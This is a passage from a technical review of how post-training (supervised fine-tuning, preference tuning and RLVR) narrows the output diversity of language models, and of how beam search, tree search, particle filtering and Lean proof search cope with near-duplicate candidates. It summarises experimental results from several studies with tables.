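Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, argue that this is why RLVR does little for the hardest problems. They drew 256 answers per problem from two small Qwen models, before and after RLVR on the MATH training set. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points on training problems that the base model had solved in 65 to 128 of its attempts, but by only 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times.

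Kim and colleagues go further, concluding that RLVR trades away performance on the hardest problems for gains on easier ones. They base this partly on the finding that the trained model never solved 16.7% of the test problems that the base model had solved one to four times. But a model with an unchanged success rate of 2 in 256 would also score zero in about 13% of repeated tests. The evidence is stronger that RLVR did not help with the hardest problems than that it made the model worse at them.

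If supervised fine-tuning goes on too long, the model's outputs may have too little variety for it to learn from during reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 5,000 programming problems and saved five checkpoints. They then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. In the table, entropy is the model's average uncertainty about the first token of its answer, and the last column is the best result on 40 test problems at any point during reinforcement learning.

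| Epochs of fine-tuning | Entropy before RL | pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

Developers often choose the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 for reinforcement learning, which here would have meant choosing the worst one. Aphale and Liu attribute this result to a feedback loop in which a narrow model writes eight near-identical programs, which earn identical rewards, so the model gets no signal for improving. In the run they describe in most detail, the 5.8-epoch model's pass@1 fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. At 2.0%, the formula implies that 85% of groups provide no training signal.

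Average accuracy alone doesn't explain how the loop starts. The formula predicts fewer wasted groups for the 5.8-epoch model than for the 1-epoch model (19% against 27%) because the 5.8-epoch model began with the highest pass@1. But the formula assumes that every problem has the same success rate. If a model always solved 18.7% of the problems and never solved the rest, every group would be all correct or all wrong, and the model would learn nothing. A confident model can therefore lose its training signal without a drop in average accuracy.

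The 33-point gap in the table also exaggerates the lasting damage, because it compares each run at its best point. In a more precise test after reinforcement learning, with 128 samples per problem, pass@10 was 59.7% for the 1-epoch model, down from 66.3% before reinforcement learning, and 55.3% for the 5.8-epoch model, down from 70.0%. All five checkpoints lost coverage, and the one fine-tuned longest lost the most.

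DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a stronger model, did not have this problem. Its pass@1 was 35% to 41% before reinforcement learning, and its pass@10 rose slightly afterward at all four fine-tuning lengths. The risk therefore seems greatest for models whose outputs both lack diversity and are often wrong.

Adding randomness did not fix the overtrained Qwen model. Aphale and Liu tried label smoothing, which trains a model to give a little probability to every token. It produced the highest pass@1 before reinforcement learning (60.0%) but the lowest peak pass@10 afterwards (21.4%). They suggest that the added probability went to tokens whether or not they led to correct programs, which is also the weakness of a high temperature.

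### The loss measured stage by stage

Olmo 3's training stages are published, so researchers can look more closely at where variety disappears. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 Olmo 3 models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. The tasks covered summaries, programming, mathematics and other reasoning, instructions, stories, and questions on which people's values differ. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and removed any written-out reasoning before measuring the answers. Their main measure was the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt.

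Besides the base model, the study covers three lines of training:

- **Think** learns from about 2.3 million reasoning texts by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then goes through preference tuning and RLVR.
- **Instruct** starts from the fine-tuned Think model and continues on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, without the reasoning texts. The same two later stages follow.
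- **RL-Zero** applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six versions that differ in their rewards or in the length of training.

The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
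| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up with almost equally narrow outputs, but nearly all of Think's loss of diversity happens in the first stage of training, while much of Instruct's happens in the second. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that preference tuning had little diversity left to remove from Think. The effect of preference tuning on diversity can therefore depend on the training that came before it.

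Instruct's diversity rose during fine-tuning, which the 38% figure for that stage does not show. Instruct began the stage as the fine-tuned Think model, which had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity, and further fine-tuning on broader data raised this to 62%. This is the study's best evidence that the narrowing comes from the training examples rather than from supervised fine-tuning itself, although the two datasets also differ in format.

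Averages also hide large differences between tasks, and no single stage is responsible for the loss of diversity on all of them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, preference tuning raised Instruct's diversity by 21% of the base model's level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. For Think, fine-tuning removed 80% of the diversity on one summary task but 45% on instructions with checkable requirements.

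### More varied wording, less varied meaning

Post-trained models can use a wider range of words while their answers become more alike in meaning. On story prompts, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while the average embedding distance between answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across all tasks, the Vendi score, which estimates the number of effectively different answers, fell from about 3.4 out of 16 to about 1.8 for the final models.

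Wording did not become more varied on every task. On GSM8K, the same measure of distinct word sequences fell from 0.45 to 0.32 for Think. Part of the increase on stories may come from less repetition within each story, because the measure pools all 16 texts and repetition within a single story also lowers the score.

The final Think and Instruct models' stories were less varied but better, according to GPT-4.1 mini, which preferred them to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. This is a clear improvement for someone who wants one good story, but someone who wants 16 different stories to choose from gets less variety than they would expect from 16 samples.

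### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers that training removed. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurement on only the correct answers, for six tasks with automatic checks. They count a loss of diversity among correct answers as real narrowing.

They estimate that real narrowing accounted for 83% of the loss of diversity on instructions with checkable requirements, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP (a set of simple programming problems) and less than 10% on HumanEval (the problems OpenAI wrote to test Codex). These shares are rough. The detailed results for the final Think model alone imply about 95% on instructions, 70% in mathematics and 65% on MBPP. The HumanEval estimate is the least reliable because the base model passed the tests in only 1.6% of its attempts, which left few correct programs to compare.

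On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers already varied little, with a Vendi score of 1.7. The final Think model's correct answers scored 1.3. Both scores come from embeddings of the whole text, so they do not count distinct ways of solving a problem.

Even so, the variety that remains seems to matter for voting and best-of-n. With its reasoning switched off, the final Think model solved about 49% of MATH algebra problems in one attempt, the same as the RL-Zero version trained on mathematics. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as far apart as Think's. Voting over 16 samples improved the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think, and its pass@16 was 79.2%, compared with 68.2%. Single-attempt accuracy cannot explain these differences, since it was the same for both models.

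That comparison is more informative than comparing the best models with the base model. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% and the final Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%, but Think had little room to improve.

### Whether the loss can be repaired after training

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time, when the finished model generates its answers, cannot restore the lost diversity by themselves, but their decoding tests support a narrower conclusion. In the main test, they turned off Think's written reasoning by starting each response with an empty reasoning block. Diversity stayed low on most tasks, and accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval.

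Summaries were an exception, although the paper reports no recovery there. Without reasoning, the embedding distance between the final Think model's summaries of a set of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and the distance also rose on both sets of news articles. The summaries became much worse, so some of the added variety probably came from errors. But on two of the three summary tasks, the fine-tuned Think model without reasoning wrote more varied summaries than the fine-tuned Instruct model, so some of the difference between the two model lines on summaries may come from the response format instead of the training data.

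The study varied the temperature only for the base model. It did not test whether raising the temperature, changing the prompt or asking for several approaches would make the outputs of the final Think and Instruct models more varied. Its results do show that switching off the reasoning is a poor remedy for low diversity.

### Whether reinforcement learning reduces coverage

A model can write more uniform answers and still solve more problems. In the Olmo 3 study, pass@16 on MATH geometry rose from 50.3% for the base model to 59.7% for Think and 63.3% for Instruct. With hundreds of samples, however, a base model can solve more problems than its post-trained versions.

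*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics tests used base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RLVR-trained models solved more problems with one sample per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate with 128 samples per problem was about 9 percentage points higher than that of its RLVR-trained version.

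The pattern strengthened as training went on. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved nearly every time and the number it never solved. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms and found only small differences between them.

Entropy usually falls during RLVR, and Yue and colleagues conclude that this contributes to the loss of coverage but does not fully account for it. They raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched that of the base model at T = 0.6. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

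The test shows that restoring the amount of randomness is not enough. Lost variety may still matter, because the matched model may have had the right entropy but lacked the right alternatives.

Yue and colleagues also claim that the base model can already produce everything the trained model writes. They found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions to two competition problems, but two problems are weak evidence for a claim about reasoning in general. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter base model reached a test accuracy of 63.4% after fine-tuning on its own correct answers and 74.2% after fine-tuning on the trained model's answers. So the two models' answers differed in some way that affected accuracy, even if the base model could in principle have written both kinds.

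### How many of the successes are lucky guesses

Critics of the coverage results argue that many of the base model's successes at high sample counts are lucky guesses. The usual check covers only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that ends in the right number counts as a solution. If each faulty solution to an AIME problem had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the right answer, 1,024 samples would succeed on 64% of problems without any sound reasoning. Guessing also favours the model with more varied answers, which is usually the base model.

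Yue and colleagues checked for sound reasoning by reading the solutions to problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base and trained models each had 25 such problems. At least one correct solution used sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. On the 2024 AIME, the same was true for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one.

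These checks show that base models can reason correctly on problems they rarely solve. But the checks are too small to establish the size of the coverage gap on AIME, where one or two problems can change the comparison. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe examined a model's new successes beyond 1,024 samples and found that lucky guesses can account for gains at very large sample sizes.

Programming is a better test, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same reversal on three programming benchmarks, although the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training. The objection therefore weakens the evidence from AIME more than it weakens the general finding.

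### Gains and losses problem by problem

An average score can hide which problems a model has become able to solve and which it can no longer solve. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared eight models trained with RLVR with their starting models, problem by problem. Most had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and many of the starting models had already been trained on reasoning texts. The largest comparisons used up to 8,192 samples per mathematics problem.

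In all eight comparisons, the trained model lost more problems than it gained. The 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL-v2, which its developers trained for unusually long, gained 48 problems and lost 175, while both versions could solve 2,388. The imbalance was smaller in the 14-billion-parameter models, one of which gained 16 and lost 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

RLVR still greatly improved accuracy on a single attempt. On a graph-colouring task, the first version of ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 12% for the model it started from, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL answered 28% correctly with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL reached only 30% and the starting model 40%. On a few other tasks, ProRL was still more accurate at the largest number of attempts tested.

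Wu and colleagues did not check the reasoning, so some of the correct answers in these results may be lucky guesses. With 8,192 samples per problem, ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME problems and ProRL solved 83.3%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random that many times would have solved more than either model did. The losses on other tasks and at smaller sample sizes are harder to dismiss as the result of guessing.

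One of their experiments compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with each method. On Minerva, the base model had a pass@256 of 63.2%. Reinforcement learning lowered it to 55.1%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 66.9%. With one sample, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher, at 40.8% compared with 36.0% for the fine-tuned model. Across six benchmarks, reinforcement learning reduced coverage on four and supervised fine-tuning on none.

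Imitation can therefore widen coverage even though it removed most of the embedding diversity in the Olmo 3 models. A teacher's answers may be uniform but still contain methods or facts the student lacked. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had consistently higher pass@k than its base model. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on a teacher's solutions only for problems the base model could already solve, accuracy improved but coverage did not. They credit the wider coverage of DeepSeek's own distilled model to new knowledge, but that model also learned from far more examples, reportedly 800,000.

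Wu and colleagues also show why entropy per token can be a misleading measure of diversity. After RLVR, ProRL's average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. A 32-billion-parameter model changed in the same way. Lowering the temperature of such a model to match its token entropy before RLVR could only narrow its answers further.

### Keeping the accuracy without the narrowing

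If reinforcement learning improved accuracy only by concentrating probability on fewer outputs, any gain in accuracy would reduce variety. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how closely these two effects are linked in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and evaluated it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, sampling at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

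The training made the model's solutions start in much the same way. Across 16 answers to a problem, the base model averaged 15.6 different openings (the first 300 characters), while the trained model averaged 3.2. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright, I have this problem". The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0. Some of the base model's variety was worthless, since it often began by continuing the chat template instead of solving the problem.

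Zhang and colleagues first tried to reproduce the gain from reinforcement learning by concentrating the base model's own distribution, using a sampling method that favours whole answers with high probability rather than lowering the temperature token by token. On AIME, this brought no consistent improvement over always choosing the most probable token. On 500 MATH problems, it raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model reached 84.4%. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 400 problems, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling. Concentrating the distribution alone therefore explained little of the gain.

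They then sample solutions from the base model, but at each step they compare its most likely next token with the trained model's. If the two tokens match, they sample from the base model as usual. If the tokens differ, they insert the trained model's token and continue with the base model.

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the mixture reached a pass@1 of 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval: 77% to 109%). These few tokens had a large effect because everything after them depends on them. The mixture's solutions were about 6,200 tokens long, almost as long as the trained model's, compared with 3,200 for the base model.

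Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points to pass@1. Most of them looked like ordinary changes of wording, but some introduced a check, such as "Wait" before a conclusion.

The benefit depended on both the choice of token and its position. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, pass@1 fell to 4.5%. In another test, they kept the same "Alright" opening, then used the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagreed. This reached 14.7%, so committing to one token explains only a small part of the later gain.

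The mixture kept more variety than the trained model, with 9.7 different openings per 16 answers, and it did better with many samples. These results come from a separate, larger run:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

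The trained model's lead over the base model disappears by 256 samples, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture still leads the trained model by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). The mixture's lead over the base model is almost as large but less certain, because its interval just includes zero. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

Combining complete answers from the two models worked less well than the token mixture. When Zhang and colleagues drew 92% of the answers from the trained model and 8% from the base model, pass@1 was the same as for the token mixture, but pass@256 was only 61.5%. The token mixture's advantage came from combining the models within each solution.

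Changing the trained model's temperature did not close the gap either. Its pass@256 was 58.3% at T = 0.4, 61.4% at T = 0.6 and 59.1% at T = 0.8. These differences are too small to show that 0.6 is the best setting, but all three results were more than 6 points below 67.5%. The test was limited because it stopped at T = 0.8, kept top-p at 0.95 and did not pool samples from different temperatures.

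Lucky guesses could inflate all the figures for 256 samples, because the grading covered only final answers. They are unlikely to explain why the mixture beat the base model, because the base model's answers were even more varied. A larger practical objection is that the mixture needs more compute per sample, since it runs both models at every step. Its 256 samples per problem took about 1,000 GPU-hours, and the trained model could have drawn more samples with the same compute.

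The experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the claim that most of the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning is compatible with more varied outputs than the trained model produces. They do not claim that the loss of variety caused the coverage gap. It remains unknown whether a training method could produce a single model with both that accuracy and the greater variety.

### Why results for reinforcement learning differ

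The RL-Zero models and the model that Zhang and colleagues trained both came from applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, while Zhang and colleagues' model lost most of its different openings. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things in models that had changed by different amounts.

Embedding distance compares whole responses, both correct and incorrect, so it can stay high while the chance of solving a hard problem falls. Which model comes out ahead can also depend on the number of samples. Karouzos and colleagues stopped at 16, where all six RL-Zero models solved more MATH geometry problems than the base model. The trained model of Zhang and colleagues was also ahead at 16 samples and lost its lead only at 256, so a study that stops at 16 would miss any later reversal.

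The RL-Zero models had also changed less than the Qwen model. Their base model solved 56% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, and the six RL-Zero versions solved between 50% and 61%. By contrast, reinforcement learning nearly doubled the Qwen model's accuracy on AIME. A model that has learned little from its rewards is less likely to concentrate its outputs on the answers that earn them.

Results from one RL-Zero version suggest that a model can learn a lot without its outputs becoming uniform. After longer training on programming, this version passed HumanEval's tests in 66.5% of attempts, compared with 1.6% for the base model. Its correct programs were almost as varied in structure as the base model's (an average distance of 0.58, compared with 0.59), but less varied by a measure based on code embeddings (0.12, compared with 0.17). However, the base model had few correct programs to compare.

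The RL-Zero average is also higher because it includes summaries, stories and questions about values, which a reward for correct mathematics hardly affects. For example, the version trained on mathematics wrote stories as varied as the base model's, with an embedding distance of 0.54 for both. The coverage studies concentrate on problems with checkable answers, which the reward affects directly and to which most search methods are applied.

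## Guided search when the candidate steps are near-duplicates

Long solutions are hard for best-of-n because every step has to be right in the same sample. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model proposes a right next step half the time, only about one in a million complete samples is right. A guided search that draws 10 candidates per step, with scoring accurate enough to always pick a right one when there is one, succeeds 98% of the time and generates only 200 steps. But if the model is so confident that all 10 candidates repeat the same wrong step, the search has to take that step even if the scoring is perfect.

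### One step of beam search

A beam search might sample 20 first steps and keep the best four. If the model begins with step A 95% of the time, in various wordings, and with step B the other 5%, the 20 candidates will on average include 19 versions of A and one of B. The effective number of distinct steps (the exponential of the entropy) is only about 1.2. B doesn't appear at all in 36% of searches.

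When B does appear, it is ranked against 19 versions of A. A learned score usually varies a little with wording, so suppose each candidate's score is the step's true value plus random noise. If A and B are equally good, B finishes in the top four only 20% of the time. If B is better by one standard deviation of the noise, that rises to only about 54%, because noise often lifts at least four of the 19 versions of A above B.

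If B misses the top four, the search keeps four rewordings of A. The next round samples five continuations from each, so all 20 start from effectively the same position. If only B leads to the right answer, the search can no longer reach that answer, however accurate the later scores are.

### One expansion in tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can return to an earlier step, but that helps only if the tree contains an alternative there. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version in which each expansion samples four next steps, called children.

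With the same model, all four children are versions of A 81% of the time. This kind of search expands each position only once, so later visits return to the same four children. If one of them is B, the visit bonus is applied to each of the three versions of A separately, so with equal scores A gets about three quarters of the visits.

### How often the candidates repeat one another

Huang and colleagues measured this duplication in a pilot study. They ran beam search with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, using a beam width of 20, 20 children for each partial answer, and a process reward model to choose which candidates to keep. For each partial answer, they compared the embeddings of its continuations, from the next step to the final answer.

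Most continuations of the same partial answer had a similarity above 0.95 (the maximum is 1). When continuations were more similar, there tended to be fewer distinct final answers, with an average rank correlation close to −0.5. Steps with more varied continuations also tended to lead to higher accuracy. Huang and colleagues found similar redundancy in Monte Carlo tree search, with the larger Qwen3-32B model, and on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require several facts.

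The high similarity is weak evidence by itself, because Lee and colleagues found that correct solutions to the same problem share much of their text even when their approaches differ. The link between similarity and distinct answers is more informative. But beam search with this Llama model solves about 90% of GSM8K, so many of the repeated continuations probably repeat a correct answer. The pilot shows that much of the search is redundant, but not how often this makes the model miss a solution.

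### Spending less where the steps agree

A search can generate fewer children when most of them are near-duplicates. Huang and colleagues calculate the average embedding distance between the children of each partial answer. When this distance is relatively small, their method keeps only the two highest-scoring children and samples two continuations from each instead of the usual four. The method can make these cuts before generating the continuations because similar children tended to have similar continuations.

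The table compares each search before and after the change. The score comes from either a process reward model or the language model's own confidence, measured as average log-probability per token.

| Model and search | Score | Benchmark | Tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, beam search | Confidence | GSM8K | 3,120 → 2,580 | 89.2% → 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, beam search | Confidence | MATH-500 | 11,900 → 8,270 | 57.0% → 56.4% |
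| Llama-3.1-8B, tree search | Confidence | MATH-500 | 21,650 → 11,020 | 61.4% → 61.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, beam search | Confidence | MATH-500 | 10,050 → 7,520 | 86.7% → 85.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, tree search | Confidence | MATH-500 | 134,470 → 14,120 | 88.0% → 89.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, tree search | Reward model | MATH-500 | 27,810 → 18,100 | 84.0% → 84.0% |

The headline saving of 90% comes only from the fifth row, where the original search used nearly five times as many tokens as the same search with a reward model. Without Qwen's confidence-guided tree search, savings in the main tests ranged from 10% to 64%. Accuracy mostly stayed close to the original, but Llama's beam search lost up to 2.2 points in five of six tests and gained in none.

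Huang and colleagues support the method with a bound on how many samples a search needs to judge a step. In one version, 210 samples are enough in the worst case to estimate a partial answer's chance of leading to the right result to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and 25 are enough if the children are identical. The calculation assumes that the search can observe each child's true success rate and that children with similar embeddings have similar success rates. The experiments used only two to four children, so the bound supports the direction of the rule but not its settings.

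Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption can fail, because two steps that differ by one digit or a minus sign can lead to different answers. They also give no upper bound on the probability of discarding a correct branch. The method rescales the distances at each step so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, so some partial answers lose part of their budget even when all of them have varied children.

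The method also makes the same cuts whether the children agree on a right step or a wrong one. Like Bahuguna's rule for stopping a vote early, it reduces the compute spent on confident errors but does not correct them.

### When the score narrows the search

Selecting by score can also create duplicates, even when the model proposes varied steps. For example, particle filtering, a randomized relative of beam search, keeps N partial answers, called particles, extends each by one step and scores the results. It then draws N of them with replacement, giving higher-scoring ones a higher probability, so a high-scoring particle can appear several times in the next round while others disappear.

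The first few steps of a solution reveal little about the final result, so a good early score should usually be moderate. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared a process reward model's scores for the first 1,000 tokens of solutions with the share of continuations that ended correctly. The scores were consistently too high. Draws based on these scores also concentrated on a few particles early in the search, and runs that kept more particles active had higher accuracy.

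They measure this concentration by the effective sample size, 1 / Σ wᵢ², where wᵢ is the probability of drawing particle i. If one of eight particles has probability 0.65 and the other seven have 0.05 each, the effective sample size is about 2.3, and the next round contains about five copies of the most probable particle on average.

The remedy that Giannone and colleagues propose is to apply a temperature to the scores when the effective sample size falls to half of N or below. During the first half of the search, they set it to

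T = (N / effective sample size) × (1 − t / t_max)

where t is the current step and t_max is the maximum number of steps. In the example, a quarter of the way through the search, T is 2.64. The favourite's probability drops from 0.65 to 0.27, and the next round contains about two copies of it.

This temperature only changes the choice among partial answers that the model has already written, so it cannot introduce nonsense tokens the way a higher sampling temperature can. For the same reason, it cannot add an approach that the model never proposed.

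Giannone and colleagues tested the method on two years of the AIME competition with Qwen models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy averaged over searches with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles, before and after the change.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 9.0% → 11.2% | 4.5% → 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.6% → 21.0% | 19.8% → 25.1% |
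| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.2% → 11.4% | 16.4% → 18.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4% → 25.0% | 18.6% → 20.8% |

Accuracy rose in six of the eight cases. Each year has only 30 problems, so one problem counts for 3.3 points, although the results are averages over five runs. A second change has the model write one extra step for each particle, uses that step's score to adjust the particle's chances, and then discards the step. This raised the Qwen3 results by a further 0.6 to 2.2 points but required more computation.

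The benefit also depended on allowing longer answers. On AIME 2025, with a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer, the modified search with Qwen3-1.7B scored 18.9% and ordinary particle filtering scored 20.0%. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, the scores were 38.9% and 26.6%. Ordinary particle filtering tended to converge on short answers even when the limit was higher.

Giannone and colleagues write that their method helps most with small budgets, but their AIME results show the opposite within the range they tested. In all eight cases, the temperature change had a larger advantage when they weighted the average towards large numbers of particles. A search with only two or four particles has little variety to preserve. They also note that the method can't correct a reward model that is consistently wrong.

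### Right branches that beam search drops

Even an exact score can lead beam search away from the best answer. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple example in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. In the 20-digit version, the model picks each digit of an answer at random from 0 and 1. An answer that starts with 1 always earns a reward of 1/512. An answer that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise.

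The score of a partial answer is the exact average reward of the model's continuations. The score is 1/512 after an opening 1 and 1/1,024 after an opening 0, and it stays the same until the tenth digit. By then, 512 partial answers open with 1, and all of them outrank every one that opens with 0. A beam of width 512 or less therefore keeps only the inferior branch, which opens with 1, and returns a reward of 1/512.

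The required width doubles with every two extra digits, and for 40-digit answers the beam would have to hold more than 524,288 partial answers. Rohatgi and colleagues give a second example, in which the safe branch always earns 1/2 and a different score gives more weight to high rewards. Beam search still drops the better branch unless its width grows exponentially.

The average reward measures how well the model usually does from a position. If the score were instead the highest reward still reachable, a beam of width one would find the best answer. Choosing steps at random in proportion to the average reward also works in the first example. A third of attempts open with 0, and the scores then lead them to a reward of 1, so at least one of three attempts succeeds 70% of the time.

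Beam search can fail in another way when it scores partial answers by the model's own probability. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analyse a search that samples next tokens, estimates their probabilities from how often they appear, and keeps the most probable partial answers. They construct a case in which the right token has probability 1/C at every step. If the search draws at most C²/16 samples from each partial answer, it loses the right answer at least half the time, for any beam width from 2 to half the number of samples.

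For C = 100, even 625 samples are therefore too few. The right token is likely to appear among them, but so are many very rare tokens, and a token that appears once by luck looks much more probable than it is. Discarding tokens below a minimum estimated probability reduces the number of samples needed to roughly a multiple of C. However, the construction requires far more than C⁴ possible tokens. For C = 100, that is over 100 million, more than any real vocabulary contains, so the construction is more relevant to searches whose steps are whole phrases.

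He and colleagues also prove that, with this filter, the work the search needs grows only polynomially with the length of the answer. The corresponding guarantees for best-of-n can require exponentially more samples. But their proof assumes that, at every length, the right partial answer has a higher average log-probability per token than any wrong one. This assumption excludes the confident errors that make duplicates harmful. They also construct a case where the assumption fails and a beam of width one loses the right answer at least 75% of the time, however many samples it draws.

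### Going back to earlier steps

Beam search never restores a branch it has dropped, so an obvious remedy is to let it return to earlier branches. Ordinary tree search does this, but its tree can grow exponentially with depth, so a limited budget often runs out while the search is still on early steps. In *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limit the number of partial answers the tree keeps at each depth. Their search adds one step at a time to the most promising partial answer that still has room at the next depth.

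An optional rule deals with duplicates directly. When the search completes an answer, it deletes every remaining partial answer that shares the same opening steps, which makes room for other openings. Xu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B on competition mathematics, programming and logic puzzles:

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 40.7% | 47,900 |
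| Limited-width tree search | 41.7% | 20,900 |
| With deletion of used openings | 44.9% | 43,000 |
| With deletion and early stopping | 45.7% | 29,700 |

The early-stopping version ends the search once enough completed answers agree. Deletion added 3.2 points, more than the basic method's one-point lead over beam search, but it also doubled the number of tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra search. Deletion also doesn't guarantee a new approach, because a confident model can reword the same opening.

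On the AIME problems, 19 of the 111 successful searches succeeded after first reaching a wrong final answer. This is better evidence that going back helps than the fact that nearly all the successful searches went back at least once, because the method goes back routinely.

### Confidence as the width of a proof search

A model's training can also set the width of a search. Chen and colleagues, who had trained models to limit their confidence for best-of-n, applied the same idea to formal proofs in Lean. In their experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reads the current proof state and writes a tactic, which is a command for the next step. Lean checks the tactic and returns the new state. An attempt ends when the proof is complete, a tactic is invalid or the proof reaches a maximum length.

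No score guides these attempts, but together they explore a tree of possible proofs. Chen and colleagues first applied their loss to the probability of whole proofs, which raised the success rate on MiniF2F, a set of formalized mathematics problems, only from 37.4% to 38.7%. They then applied it to each tactic separately. The loss has a setting, B, and training largely stops raising a tactic's probability once it passes about 1/B. The model then spreads its probability over roughly B tactics at each step, so B acts as the branching factor of the search.

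A proof of k steps has a probability of about 1/B^k in such a tree, so finding it requires roughly

N > B^k

attempts. With about 4,000 attempts, the limit is around six steps for B = 4, four for B = 8, three for B = 16 and two for B = 32. A narrow tree reaches longer proofs, but only those built from the model's favourite tactics. A wide tree includes less likely tactics but makes long proofs too rare to find.

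| Training setting | Mathlib | MiniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (B = 1) | 55.6% | 37.4% |
| B = 4 | 56.4% | 39.0% |
| B = 8 | 56.1% | 39.5% |
| B = 16 | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| B = 32 | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| All five models together | 62.2% | 43.6% |
| Standard, with five times as many attempts | 57.0% | 39.5% |

On theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, no single setting beat standard training by more than 0.9 points. But the five models proved different theorems, and together they proved 62.2%, compared with 57.0% for the standard model with the same total number of attempts. On MiniF2F, the figures were 43.6% and 39.5%.

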